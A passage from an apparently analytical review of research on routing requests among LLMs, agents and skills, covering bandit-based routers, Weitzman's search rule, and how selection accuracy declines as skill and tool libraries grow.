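The rule favours testing agents whose success rates are uncertain. Suppose the router has an agent that solves 60% of tasks and could test two others, each with an expected rate of 50%. A test costs the equivalent of two percentage points. If the first agent's rate has a standard deviation of 20 points, its reservation value is about 68%, so it is worth testing. If the second's has a standard deviation of 5 points, its reservation value is only 50%, so the router should not test it. In a pool of thousands, the router could skip every agent like the second.

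Weitzman's proof assumes that the router knows the distributions, that the agents' values are independent, that a test reveals an agent's value exactly, and that the router must test an agent before using it. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes some of these assumptions. Its router, developed at Google DeepMind, starts with a prediction of each model's result that takes little compute, and can use more compute to get a better one. In the maths test, for example, the better prediction uses the first 20 tokens (word fragments) of the model's reasoning. The router may also choose a model without inspecting it. This makes finding the best policy computationally intractable in general, so the router sets one model aside as a fallback and applies Weitzman's rule to the rest. After each inspection, it updates its predictions for similar models.

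The results below are regret plus inspection fees, averaged over a range of fees, so lower is better. The "close rivals" method inspects models whose predicted performance before inspection is close to the best, and it has the same inspection budget as the Weitzman-based router.

| Method | Maths, 2 models | Factual questions, 3 models | Mixed benchmarks, over 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect none | 0.117 | 0.150 | 0.393 |
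| Inspect all | 0.128 | 0.141 | 2.356 |
| Inspect close rivals | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.389 |
| Weitzman-based router | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.386 |

With over 100 models, inspecting all of them is far too expensive, but the Weitzman-based router does only 2% better than inspecting none. Its advantage is larger with two or three models. Fisch and colleagues argue that difficulty depends less on the number of models than on how hard it is to tell the leading ones apart. Even before fees, inspecting every model in the large pool led to worse choices than the router made, with a regret of 0.370 against 0.311. The optimizer's curse may be partly responsible.

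### Routers that learn from partial feedback

Most routers that learn from their own choices have had very small pools. *Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback* (2026) uses four models and cites earlier studies with two, four and six. Guan and colleagues ran one of the largest tests with full agents, increasing the pool from five to 100 with a shortlist of three. Accuracy stayed fairly stable and was highest at 20 agents. In a separate test on medical questions, accuracy rose from 74% to 79% when they added LinUCB to the shortlist. Under the protocol, that test had only 100 questions, so the difference could easily be chance.

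*OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows how slow learning can be even with ten models. It uses a version of LinUCB with separate weights for each model. The 424 features describe only the request, so a result from one model gives no information about the other nine. The researchers trained four variants on 5,000 requests, revealing only the chosen model's result each time. On a public test that combines accuracy and cost, the variants scored between 69.8 and 70.7, so they gained almost nothing over always using one cheap model, DeepSeek-chat, which scored 70.3.

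The version that Bao and colleagues submitted to the public leaderboard scored 72.1. It started from a separate set of requests on which they had run all ten models, and then learned from partial feedback. It was 75.5% accurate, compared with 70.3% for DeepSeek-chat, but cost ten times as much ($1.00 per thousand requests against $0.10). The complete records of how all ten models did on the separate set probably contributed most of the improvement, and an operator has to pay for such records in advance. Running ten models on 5,000 requests takes 50,000 runs, and running 1,000 agents on the same requests would take five million.

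*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains for BaRP, a neural network that chooses among 11 models. BaRP averaged 70.8% over eight sets of tasks. That is 17% higher in relative terms than GraphRouter, a router trained on complete records, and BaRP cost half as much. GraphRouter is a weak baseline, though, because always using the largest model scored 68.5%. BaRP's saving over the largest model is more impressive, since it scored slightly higher at a seventh of the cost.

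In training, BaRP could also learn how several models did on the same request, which a live router cannot do if each request arrives only once. Wei and colleagues went through the same recorded requests 100 times, and the router could pick a different model each time. This repetition may help explain why they found BaRP far better than a standard linear bandit method, while *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) found that it scored below the same method in seven of nine settings.

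Sridhar and colleagues estimate some of the missing results. After the chosen model answers, a predictor trained on past records estimates how m related models would have done, and the router learns from these estimates as well as the real result. If the estimates are accurate, the K in the regret formula becomes K/(m + 1). With 11 models and four estimates per request, the router would learn as if it were choosing between about two models. Inaccurate estimates can make the router worse, so a second version also runs a learner that uses only real results, and gives more weight to whichever learner is doing better.

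On a score that combines accuracy and cost, the second version beat the strongest competing online router by an average of 7.0%, 2.3% and 0.8% on three benchmarks. On the first benchmark, when the score gave accuracy the most weight, it closed about 60% of the gap between ordinary LinUCB and a LinUCB given every model's result. The method might help more in a large pool, where more results are missing, but the predictor needs past records of the agents or of others like them.

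Learning is harder still when new models keep arriving. Li and Li (2025), in *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs*, consider an operator who can keep only a few models running and can change them only at fixed times. Trying a new model may mean doing without a reliable one until the next change. Their router, StageRoute, chooses which models to run by adding an uncertainty bonus to each model's estimated quality and estimating its cost optimistically. In the main simulation, StageRoute chose from 11 models, ran at most five at a time, and could change them every 1,000 requests. Its regret grew more slowly than that of a greedy method or random selection.

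Li and Li prove that part of StageRoute's regret can grow in proportion to NT/(MS), where N is the number of models that arrive, T the number of requests, M the number of models that can run at once and S the number of periods between changes to the running models. The simulation's 36,497 requests allowed about 37 periods, so a router running five models at once could try at most 185, and would never try most of a pool of 1,000. Li and Li recommend running about N^(2/3) models at once, or 100 if 1,000 arrive, but Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service allows 32 standard deployments per resource by default. Deployment limits matter less for agents that their providers host, since a router can call those without first deploying them.

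### Who pays for the trials

When a router learns from live requests, some users get worse results while it tries out unfamiliar agents. Suppose a company has an agent that solves 70% of tasks and adds 1,000 new ones that solve 40% on average. If each new agent gets one task that the existing agent would have handled, about 300 fewer tasks will be solved, and one trial is too few to judge an agent. The users who get the worse results may gain nothing, because the benefit goes to later users. People with unusual requests are in the worst position, because few others make similar requests and they must go through more of the failed trials themselves.

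The operator can take on the cost instead by running both the trusted agent and the newcomer on the same request and returning only the trusted agent's result. This roughly doubles the computing cost of those requests. Running both agents works for summarising a contract but not for sending an email or booking a flight, unless the newcomer runs in a simulated environment. The operator can also test agents on prepared tasks before any user relies on them, though the results may not carry over to real requests. In a decentralised version of Fisch and colleagues' system, each model's provider pays to estimate how well the model would handle a request before accepting it. Providers have a reason to do this only when it increases their own profit, so they may skip estimates that would improve the user's result.

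Learning how good an agent is also requires judging each result. A user may not notice a mistake in a summary, and an LLM judge costs money and makes errors. Guan and colleagues use a router that partly rewards agents for agreeing with the majority, but they warn that this can reinforce a wrong answer that many agents share.

Researchers have mostly avoided these costs by replaying recorded answers. *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (2026) cites the expense of live trials as its reason. The routers of Wei and colleagues, Sridhar and colleagues, and Li and Li also learned from recorded results. Their regret figures therefore measure how many good answers a router would have missed, but not how users would react to an untested agent.

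## Experiments that lengthen the list of candidates

A router that reads agents' descriptions can choose one without trying them out first, but as the pool grows, it has more descriptions to tell apart. Two studies from 2026 measured the effect by adding candidates and counting how often the router still chose well. One used artificial libraries of up to 200 skills, and the other used the 584 tools of Gillespie and Perry's office assistant. Both scored only the router's choice, not how well the chosen skill or tool then did the job.

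### Artificial skill libraries

Developers often divide a job among several agents, such as one that writes code and one that reviews it. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, turned each agent's role into a skill for a single agent. On three benchmarks this cut token use by 54% on average, with about the same accuracy. The single agent had only three or four skills, so Li then tested many more.

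Li created 200 skills in eight domains, such as mathematics and translation. Each domain had five categories of five skills. To make a library of 50, Li sampled 50 of these skills at random. For each test, Li picked one skill from the library and generated a request meant to fit only that skill, such as adding up three numbers for "Calculate Sum". The model received the request and a list of every skill in the library, and had to reply with the ID of one skill. Any ID other than that of the skill Li had picked counted as an error.

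The two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both date from 2024. Their accuracy was above 90% with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% with 200. Li fitted this curve to the results:

accuracy = a / (1 + (n/k)^g).

Here n is the number of skills and a is the accuracy in a small library, about 97%. Accuracy falls to half of a when the library reaches k skills, which was 92 for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o. The exponent g sets how abruptly accuracy falls, and was 1.72 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.56 for GPT-4o. If g were 1, the curve would nearly match Luce's choice rule with a constant lead over every rival. Both exponents were above 1, so accuracy fell more steeply than a constant lead would predict.

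The fitted curve is much smoother than the phase transition Li describes, in which accuracy is stable up to a critical size and then drops sharply. With g at 1.72, accuracy falls from 74% at half of k to 23% at twice k. If g were 20, it would fall from 97% to almost zero over the same range. GPT-4o-mini's curve is steepest at around 42 skills, where each added skill lowers accuracy by about 0.65 percentage points.

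In a larger study, *The Scaling Laws of Skills in LLM Agent Systems*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,141 real skills and found that accuracy fell with the logarithm of the library's size. On this curve, each doubling of the library lowers accuracy by the same number of points, and there is no critical size. Li's curve has a different shape, but both curves explain more than 97% of the variation in their studies' data, so a good fit doesn't settle which shape is right. The two are hard to tell apart above about 50 skills, because Li's curve also falls by a roughly constant amount from 50 to 200 skills, about 26 points per doubling.

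*SkillCoach* (2026) looks for a "degradation boundary", the first library size at which F1 has dropped by at least 0.10 and does not recover. Even strong models reached it after fairly small additions. The boundary can help an operator decide when to stop adding skills, but it isn't evidence of a phase transition, since any steady decline would eventually add up to a 0.10 drop.

### Look-alike skills

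Li's accuracy figures may depend more on which skills the libraries contained than on how many. Suppose a router always identified the right category but guessed blindly among the skills in it. In a library of 20, the right skill is usually the only one from its category, so the router would do well. In the full set of 200, there are always four others from the same category, so the router would be right one time in five. The table compares this hypothetical router with the curve for GPT-4o-mini.

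| Skills in the library | Fitted curve, GPT-4o-mini | Right category, then a blind guess |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 83% |
| 50 | 72% | 61% |
| 100 | 45% | 39% |
| 150 | 29% | 27% |
| 200 | 20% | 20% |

The similarity doesn't prove that GPT-4o-mini was guessing within categories, but it shows that look-alikes alone could produce a decline this steep. Real tools can be much easier to tell apart. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), an LLM given every tool's description was 92.4% accurate with 15 tools from ToolBench, a standard set of public web services, and still 78.2% accurate with 640.

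Li also tested the effect of similar skills directly, by adding competitors whose descriptions resembled those of the original skills. With 20 distinct skills, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both chose correctly every time. With ten skills and one competitor for each, also 20 in total, accuracy was 18 to 30 percentage points lower. With two competitors for each of the ten skills, GPT-4o chose correctly 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%.

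It is less clear how many of these errors would have mattered to a user. Li's main text describes competitors that do something different from the original skill, such as averaging numbers instead of adding them. But in the appendix, the competitors do the same job as the original, as when "Calculate Sum" competes with "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers". GPT-4o-mini would be unlikely to pick the wrong skill most of the time if only one of the three could add. If all three can add, the model has little basis for choosing the one Li marked as correct, and a random guess would be right 33% of the time. The experiment would then show that near-duplicates make a router's choice unpredictable, but not that users get worse results.

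### Longer prompts

Adding skills also lengthens the prompt, and Li did not try to separate the two effects in the main experiment. In a further test, Li added each skill's instructions to the prompt, in versions of roughly 30, 100 and 300 tokens. With 150 skills, the longest version adds about 40,000 tokens more than the shortest, yet the accuracy curves largely overlapped. Length alone therefore seems to do little harm, although much of the added text was routine instructions that a model could easily ignore.

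Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, tried to separate the effects in agents that carried out whole tasks. The share of tasks completed was 21 percentage points lower with a library of 202 skills than with one containing only skills known to help with the task. Changes in which skills the agents loaded accounted for 14 of those points. These changes included runs in which the agents loaded no skills, a failure that Liu and colleagues also found. The other seven points came from agents doing worse work after making the same kind of choice, which Song and Wei attribute to the longer context.

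The seven-point estimate has a 95% interval from −13 to 25, so the longer context could have had no effect or a large one. Changed choices accounted for most of the decline for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, longer context had the larger estimated effect (11 points, against 4 for changed choices), but neither estimate was distinguishable from zero.

### An office assistant with 584 tools

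Gillespie and Perry used a catalogue from a deployed product and tested three newer models on pools ranging from 10 agents with 51 tools to all 110 agents with 584. When a request named the program to use, F1 stayed above 90%. Implicit requests such as "email the team" were much harder. The table shows the results for these requests with the smallest and largest pools, in percent.

| Model and method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
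|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, flat routing | 68.1 → 60.2 | 55.2 → 37.3 | 58.2 → 42.1 |
| GPT-5.4, shortlist of 20 | 73.7 → 72.5 | 62.0 → 47.3 | 64.7 → 52.5 |
| GPT-5.1, flat routing | 76.5 → 62.5 | 58.8 → 34.7 | 63.7 → 40.6 |
| GPT-5.1, shortlist of 20 | 80.8 → 77.4 | 63.8 → 45.1 | 68.6 → 51.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, flat routing | 79.1 → 68.6 | 61.8 → 39.4 | 66.3 → 45.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shortlist of 20 | 80.4 → 78.3 | 64.2 → 49.8 | 68.6 → 55.9 |

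With flat routing, F1 fell by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.4 declined gradually, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed between 64% and 67% up to 230 tools, then dropped to 56% at 325. That drop looks more like a threshold, but it may also come from the particular agents added at that point.

To check whether F1 fell only because a larger pool can serve more kinds of request, including harder ones, Gillespie and Perry followed 731 implicit requests whose target tools were in the pool at every size. GPT-5.4's F1 on these requests fell from 58.2% to 43.3% as the pool grew, so harder requests can't explain most of the decline. The growing number of acceptable tools may still explain part of it, because a new tool can also suit an old request.

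Precision fell much less than recall in every row of the table. With a shortlist, it fell by only one to three points while the catalogue grew more than elevenfold. So the tools the router picked were nearly as likely to be acceptable as before, but the router left out more of the other acceptable ones, which may not harm the user.

### Measuring the retrieval gap and the confusion gap

To find out where the losses came from, Gillespie and Perry had GPT-5.4 choose from oracle shortlists. Each of these artificial lists contained every acceptable tool and enough random ones to bring the total to 20. The confusion gap is the shortfall from a perfect score on these lists.

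The retrieval gap is the difference between this result and GPT-5.4's score under flat routing. Flat routing has no search step that could miss a tool, so here the gap measures how much GPT-5.4 would gain if a perfect search shortened its list. The table gives F1 in percent and the gaps in percentage points.

| | 51 tools | 584 tools |
|---|---|---|
| F1 with the oracle shortlist | 79 | 69 |
| F1 with flat routing | 58 | 42 |
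| Confusion gap (100 minus oracle shortlist) | 21 | 31 |
| Retrieval gap (oracle shortlist minus flat) | 21 | 27 |

Flat routing lost 16 points as the catalogue grew. Routing with the oracle shortlist also lost 10 points, even though the shortlist always had 20 tools, so the longer list can account for only about six of the 16.

The ten-point fall came mainly from GPT-5.4 leaving out more of the acceptable tools, since recall with the oracle shortlist fell by 15 points while precision was fairly stable. The oracle shortlists actually contained slightly fewer wrong options. Requests had 3.2 acceptable tools on average instead of 1.6, which left room for about 17 random tools instead of 18. Choosing a tool at random would have been right 16% of the time instead of 8%.

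The increase in acceptable tools is large enough to explain the whole fall in GPT-5.4's F1 from 79% to 69%. A router that always named exactly one tool, and always an acceptable one, would have an F1 of about 77% when 1.6 tools are acceptable on average and 48% when 3.2 are. GPT-5.4 fell by only ten points rather than 29, so it probably named more tools when more were acceptable. The set of requests changed too, so the exact effect of the increase is unknown, but the fall is only weak evidence that GPT-5.4 became worse at finding a tool that would do the job.

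Much of the retrieval gap that remains after a good search is probably confusion between similar tools. The embedding search had 93% recall in the full catalogue, yet GPT-5.4 scored only 52.5% with its shortlists, about 16 points below its score with the oracle shortlist. The missing 7% would account for about five of those points, and the order of the oracle shortlist, which put acceptable tools first, explains a little more. Most of the rest probably comes from the look-alikes that a real search returns, since the other tools in the oracle shortlist were random.

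In *The Router Within*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance in a library of 26,262 skills. An embedding search gave Qwen3-32B, an open model, 20 candidates for each task. About 93% of the lists contained a suitable skill, but the model chose a suitable one on only 64% of tasks. The search failed on about 7% of tasks, and the model's choice on another 29%. Unlike Li, they gave credit for any skill that an LLM judge considered at least as good as the labelled answer, so near-duplicates don't explain these errors.

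### What a shortlist recovers

In Gillespie and Perry's full catalogue, shortlisting by embedding raised F1 by 10 to 11 points for all three models. The gain was only 3.1 points on the 731 requests they tested at every pool size, so most of the benefit must have come from requests added to the test as the pool grew.

The quality of the search mattered more than the length of the shortlist. F1 stopped improving at around ten tools, and lists of 20 and 50 gave statistically indistinguishable results. The tools added to a longer list are the least similar to the request, so they are probably easy to reject. BM25, a standard keyword method that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones, scored below flat routing, which uses no search, at every pool size. This is probably because implicit requests may share no distinctive word with the right tool's description. An older embedding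 model, e5-large-v2, also scored below flat routing. The best search used a general-purpose embedding model from OpenAI, which beat even a version of e5 trained specifically to find tools.

Part of the gain came from the router's tendency to pick tools near the top of a list, because the search puts the closest match first. When Gillespie and Perry shuffled the shortlists, the gain over flat routing, averaged across all pool sizes, fell from 8.8 to 6.8 points. Shuffling the oracle shortlists lowered scores by 3.8 points, so the ceilings of 79% and 69% are probably a few points too high.

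Shortlisting also helped on the 1,435 production requests labelled by linguists, raising scores by 10 to 17 points, although scores were 10 to 15 points lower than on the test requests. Results on the test requests therefore show fairly well how much shortlisting helps, but they overstate the router's accuracy in use.

A large enough pool requires some kind of search. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, the descriptions of 752 Alibaba Cloud tools exceeded the LLM's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in. With 3,616 tools and a shortlist of 15, the best search method was 81.6% accurate, and two others were 72.1% and 70.6% accurate.

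### General-purpose agents that absorb requests

A new agent can take requests from existing agents that it doesn't closely resemble. Gillespie and Perry found that general-purpose agents took requests that belonged to more specific ones. A broad description fits almost any request moderately well, and it may fit a vague request at least as well as any specialist's description does. One general-purpose agent could therefore take requests from dozens of specialists, whereas a second email agent competes mainly with the first.

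Song and Wei, whose library holds 202 skills, describe a task of finding the causes of unusual trends in data. The task came with four helpful skills, including ones for cleaning data and analysing causes. In 37 runs, the agent first picked "senior-data-scientist", a skill added to the library from a task about powerlifting scores.

Chen, Yu and colleagues call these overly general skills "black-hole skills". They report that as a library grows, a router first confuses similar skills, then chooses skills from unrelated groups, and eventually sends requests to the black-hole skills. Optimising the library using these findings cut the share of hijacked requests from 22.4% to 4.1% and raised accuracy from 71.3% to 91.7%. Much of the damage can therefore be avoided without removing most of the library.

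Absorption isn't always harmful, since a good general-purpose agent may do the job as well as a specialist. Label-based scores can't show whether it does, because they depend on whether someone marked the general-purpose agent as acceptable. To find out, an operator would have to run both agents and compare the results.

### Whether stronger models escape the decline

Of the two models Li tested, GPT-4o is the more capable, but its accuracy halved at a slightly smaller library size than GPT-4o-mini's (84 skills against 92). Li suggests that this may be chance, or that a capable model isn't necessarily good at telling many similar options apart. With two competitors per skill, however, GPT-4o did far better than GPT-4o-mini.

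The newer models that Gillespie and Perry tested also scored lower as the pool grew. GPT-5.4 lost the fewest points but also started lowest. With the full catalogue, the three models' flat-routing scores were within about five points of each other. Chen, Yu and colleagues found a logarithmic decline in all 15 models they tested. In some tests, more capable models were more accurate at a given pool size, but their accuracy still fell as the pool grew. The companies have since released stronger models, which may decline more slowly.

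A model's capability also matters when it searches a library instead of reading all of it. *SkillsVote* (2026) tested such a system on libraries of 1,000 to 79,141 skills. The cost per request barely changed, but GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, did worse at 50,000 skills and above.

The way a model makes its choice can matter more than its size. Chen, Wang and colleagues built a router called GAVEL, which has the agent's own LLM assess skills separately instead of picking one from a list. When someone installs a skill, the LLM processes its full text once, and GAVEL stores numbers from the model's internal activity. For each new task, GAVEL uses a small trained component to compare these with the corresponding numbers for the task, and keeps about nine skills on average. The LLM then assesses each of these separately, and GAVEL combines the initial match with two scores from that assessment: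 how much the skill's text helps the LLM predict the wording of the task, and how strongly the LLM favours "yes" over "no" when asked whether the skill provides what the task needs.

In the library of 26,262 skills, GAVEL raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 64% to 87%. Part of the gain came from using full texts instead of short descriptions, but giving the model 20 full texts in one list raised accuracy to only 71%. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, GAVEL also beat Qwen3-32B choosing from a list of descriptions. GAVEL's accuracy rose with larger and newer models, but one newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, was still 12.2 points less accurate when picking from a list than when used in GAVEL. A router can therefore fail to pick the right skill from a list even when its LLM has the information it needs.

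### Hierarchical routing

A hierarchical router first chooses a group of candidates and then a member of that group, so it never has to compare the whole pool at once. Under Luce's choice rule, if the right option scores 5 higher than every rival, a router picks correctly from 100 agents 60% of the time. If it chooses one of ten groups and then one of ten agents, with the same 5-point lead at each step, it is right 89% of the time. But the first choice has to be easy, because if the right group leads the others by only 2, the router finds the right agent 43% of the time, which is worse than flat routing.

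Li tested hierarchical routing on libraries of up to 120 skills, arranged in groups of three near-synonyms. With 60 or more skills, it raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to between 83% and 85%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. Choosing the right group was easy because the groups had clear labels, such as "Summation" and "Email Writing", and each request belonged to exactly one.

The success of the second step is harder to explain, because if the three skills in a group really are interchangeable, a router that finds the right group should pick the labelled skill only a third of the time. In Li's sample prompt, the labelled skill is first on the list. If it was first throughout the experiment, a model could score well by favouring the first option, and the gain from hierarchical routing would be partly an artefact of this ordering.

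In Gillespie and Perry's hierarchical router, an LLM first chose a pack, the set of tools that belongs to one agent, and then chose a tool. Its F1 in the full catalogue was 47.9%, which was higher than flat routing's 41% to 46%, depending on the model, but lower than the 52.5% that GPT-5.4 achieved with the best embedding search.

In both studies, then, hierarchical routing beat flat routing in a large pool. Li did not compare hierarchical routing with a search over individual skills, which beat it in Gillespie and Perry's catalogue. Their router was weakest at choosing packs. They instructed the LLM to include any pack that might be relevant, but it chose only 1.2 on average, and 17% of the time it missed every suitable one, an error the second step can't correct. An embedding search over tools can put Gmail's and Outlook's send functions on the same shortlist, but a router that chooses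 a pack first must decide between the two programs before it sees either function.

Searching for packs of tools by embedding gave scores two to four points lower than searching for individual tools. A single description of an agent with many functions may match a specific request poorly. OpenAI's tool search, which also works with groups of tools, lowered F1 by 6.3 points with ten agents but raised it by seven to nine points with 30 or more. In a small pool, the extra search step added a chance of error without making the choice much easier.

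How an operator groups the candidates may matter as much as whether they use groups. Li's groups put skills with the same function together, while Gillespie and Perry's packs can separate tools that do the same thing. One way to avoid this separation is to let a candidate belong to several groups. In *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026), an LLM arranged a skill library both as a tree, where only one path leads to each skill, and as a graph, where several paths can. The graph gave better results. In an office assistant, for example, Gmail's send function could belong to both "Gmail" and "messages", and the router could find it through either group.

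## Experiments in which an agent must choose helpers while doing the task

A model asked only to pick from a list will usually pick something, but an agent in the middle of a task can carry on without help and may never consider whether one of its skills would be useful. Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens as a skill library grows. They used 82 of the 87 *SkillsBench* tasks, excluding five that did not run reliably. Each task comes with one to seven relevant skills (2.5 on average) and a program that checks the result. The researchers always installed the relevant skills, then added up to 10,000 irrelevant ones from a marketplace.

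The agents ran on three open-weight models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, and attempted each task three times in each condition. As usual with skills, they saw only each skill's name, description and file location until they opened, or "loaded", it. The prompt required them to check for a matching skill before running any commands.

| Irrelevant skills | Relevant skills loaded | Runs that loaded no skill | Tasks solved at least once in three runs |
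|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

### Under-use rather than wrong choices

The average number of skills that agents loaded per run fell from 1.72 to 0.66. If they had been confusing relevant skills with irrelevant ones, that number would have stayed about the same. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, agents loaded an irrelevant one in only 7% of runs. In about half of those runs, it closely resembled a relevant skill that the agent had missed, such as "pdf-reader" instead of "pdf". In runs where agents loaded anything, 76% to 89% of what they loaded was relevant, depending on the model. Gillespie and Perry's router showed a milder version of this pattern, with recall falling much more than precision.

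When Liu and colleagues asked the same models only to choose skills, the models found 98.4% of the relevant ones with no irrelevant skills present and 73.9% among 1,000 irrelevant ones, so the choice itself had become harder. If agents doing the task had kept loading the same share of the skills they could identify, they would have loaded about 55% of the relevant ones in the larger pool. They loaded 27.4%, so more than half of the fall in loading seems to come from having to choose while working.

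Some of this under-use may be deliberate. Naming a skill takes a model almost no effort, but loading one takes a step, and an agent may think it already knows how to do the job. However, agents also solved fewer tasks, which suggests that they often needed the skills they ignored.

### What success rates hide

Success fell less than the loading of relevant skills did (by a quarter, compared with almost two-thirds), mainly because agents can solve many tasks without skills. With no skills installed, the three models solved 29.2% of tasks on average, so the relevant skills added 22.4 percentage points in the smallest library. With 100 irrelevant skills, agents loaded over a quarter fewer relevant skills but kept about 90% of this benefit. With 1,000, they lost 58% of it, which is close to the percentage fall in loading.

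Counting a task as solved if any of three runs succeeds also hides declining reliability. If an agent's chance of solving a task in one run falls from 80% to 50%, its chance of solving it at least once in three runs falls only from 99% to 88%.

An agent's success rate can therefore stay high even when it has stopped loading most of the relevant skills. Liu and colleagues found the clearest example in a smaller test of 37 tasks. With 1,000 irrelevant skills added, Claude Opus 4.6 solved only one fewer task than with none, but the share of relevant skills it loaded fell from 81.3% to 30.9%. The share fell from 77.4% to 43.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 76.2% to 49.3% for GPT-5.4. An operator who tracked only success would have little warning of this decline before Claude faced a task it could not solve without a skill.

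### Descriptions or length?

A thousand extra skills make the prompt much longer, and the length alone could distract an agent. To test this on ten tasks, Liu and colleagues masked every irrelevant skill by replacing its name, description and location with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. On the same tasks, they also tried a "plan-first" prompt, which left the descriptions readable but told the agent to consider which skills it needed before starting.

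| Condition | Relevant skills loaded | Runs that loaded no skill |
|---|---|---|
| No irrelevant skills | 73.5% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 irrelevant skills | 18.6% | 62.2% |
| 1,000 irrelevant skills, masked | 63.9% | 23.6% |
| 1,000 irrelevant skills, plan-first prompt | 44.6% | 15.7% |

Masking recovered 45 of the 55 points that agents had lost, so length can explain only a small part of the decline. Li's experiment with longer skill instructions also suggested this. Masking only the descriptions worked about as well as masking everything (63.3%), while masking only the names raised the figure to 43.7%. These two results come from one run per task and model.

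However, masking also leaves the relevant skills as the only readable entries in the list, so an agent can spot them without comparing them with other skills. The test shows that a long list does little harm if most of it is meaningless, but it doesn't show how similar the other descriptions must be to the relevant skills to cause trouble.

The plan-first prompt led most agents to load at least one skill, but they still missed more than half of the relevant ones. In their opening plans, they named only 39.9% of the relevant skills. The same models named 70.6% when they saw nearly the same text and only had to choose skills. On a cruise-control task, for example, GLM-5 planned to load three skills, loaded one and failed. Liu and colleagues suggest that each description works as a small conditional instruction ("load this if the situation arises"), so an agent must keep track of a thousand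 of them while it works. They infer this from the agents' behaviour, not from measurements inside the models.

### Choosing beforehand

An operator can separate the two jobs by choosing a few skills before the agent starts. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of doing this, each of which showed the agent at most five skills:

- An LLM reads the whole list and chooses.
- An embedding search returns the five closest matches to the task.
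- An LLM writes several search queries, each covering a different part of the task. The search collects about 100 candidates, and the LLM chooses from those.

| Irrelevant skills and method | Relevant skills chosen | Relevant skills loaded | Tasks solved | Tokens per run | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, no choice beforehand | – | 27.4% | 38.6% | 1,966,000 | – |
| 1,000, LLM | 73.9% | 62.0% | 51.6% | 547,000 | 19 seconds |
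| 1,000, search | 74.1% | 58.6% | 46.5% | 503,000 | not measured |
| 1,000, search and LLM | 81.9% | 67.1% | 52.8% | 554,000 | 41 seconds |
| 10,000, search | 62.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 469,000 | not measured |
| 10,000, search and LLM | 72.2% | 55.2% | 50.4% | 547,000 | not measured |

With 1,000 irrelevant skills, all three methods solved more tasks than leaving the choice to the agent, and used about a quarter of the tokens. The full list is roughly 36,000 tokens long. An agent that works from it processes it again at every step, whereas an LLM that chooses beforehand reads it once. Choosing beforehand adds a delay that is small next to a run of 15 minutes or more, but it would be noticeable in an assistant that only has to send an email.

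At this size, the LLM alone and the combined method performed almost equally well, differing by three solved tasks out of 246 combinations of task and model. At 10,000 skills, Liu and colleagues considered the full list too long for an LLM to read, and the combined method clearly beat search alone. It solved nearly as many tasks as agents with no irrelevant skills. A single query can focus on one part of a task and miss skills for the others. At 10,000 skills, the candidates from several queries included every relevant skill for 86% of tasks, compared with 78% for an equally large set from a single query.

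The combined method still lost relevant skills at each stage. Out of every 100, the search found about 92, the LLM chose 72 and the agent loaded 55. Retrieval therefore lost about 8, confusion about 20 and under-use about 17. Agents loaded about three-quarters of the relevant skills they were shown, roughly the same share as when the library contained only relevant skills. Choosing skills beforehand removes the effect of a large library, but agents still tend to skip some of the skills they are shown.

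In small libraries this tendency is the main problem, and choosing skills beforehand doesn't help. With ten irrelevant skills, none of the three methods solved more tasks than leaving the choice to the agent. With 100 irrelevant skills, the LLM method raised the share of tasks solved from 49.4% to 54.9%.

### Needs that appear midway

An agent cannot load a skill that the earlier choice left out. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the pool, agents using the three methods saw an average of between 1.78 and 1.97 of the 2.52 relevant skills per task. The task description may also not indicate a need that emerges later, such as repairing a damaged file.

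Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking*, compared skill searches based on the initial request with searches based on the agent's current situation. At the same points in the same tasks, the top three results included a suitable skill 11.5% of the time when the search used the initial request and 38.5% when it used the current situation. A search that ignores what the agent has already done can suggest looking up a passport number the agent has already saved. Searches based on the current situation raised task completion by 2.9 and 5.6 percentage points at the two easier difficulty levels, but lowered it by 2.1 points at the hardest.

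Lin and colleagues' system, JitSkill, keeps a record of completed steps and failed attempts, and uses it both to choose skills and to guide the agent. When they fixed the choice of skills at the start, success fell by 8.9 points on tasks in simulated apps and 10.7 points on simulated household tasks. On *SkillsBench*, JitSkill solved 15.7% of tasks, compared with 13.0% for the best competing method that chose skills during the task and 12.6% for the best that chose them beforehand. Choosing skills during the task made almost no difference on *SkillsBench* unless the system also kept track of progress.

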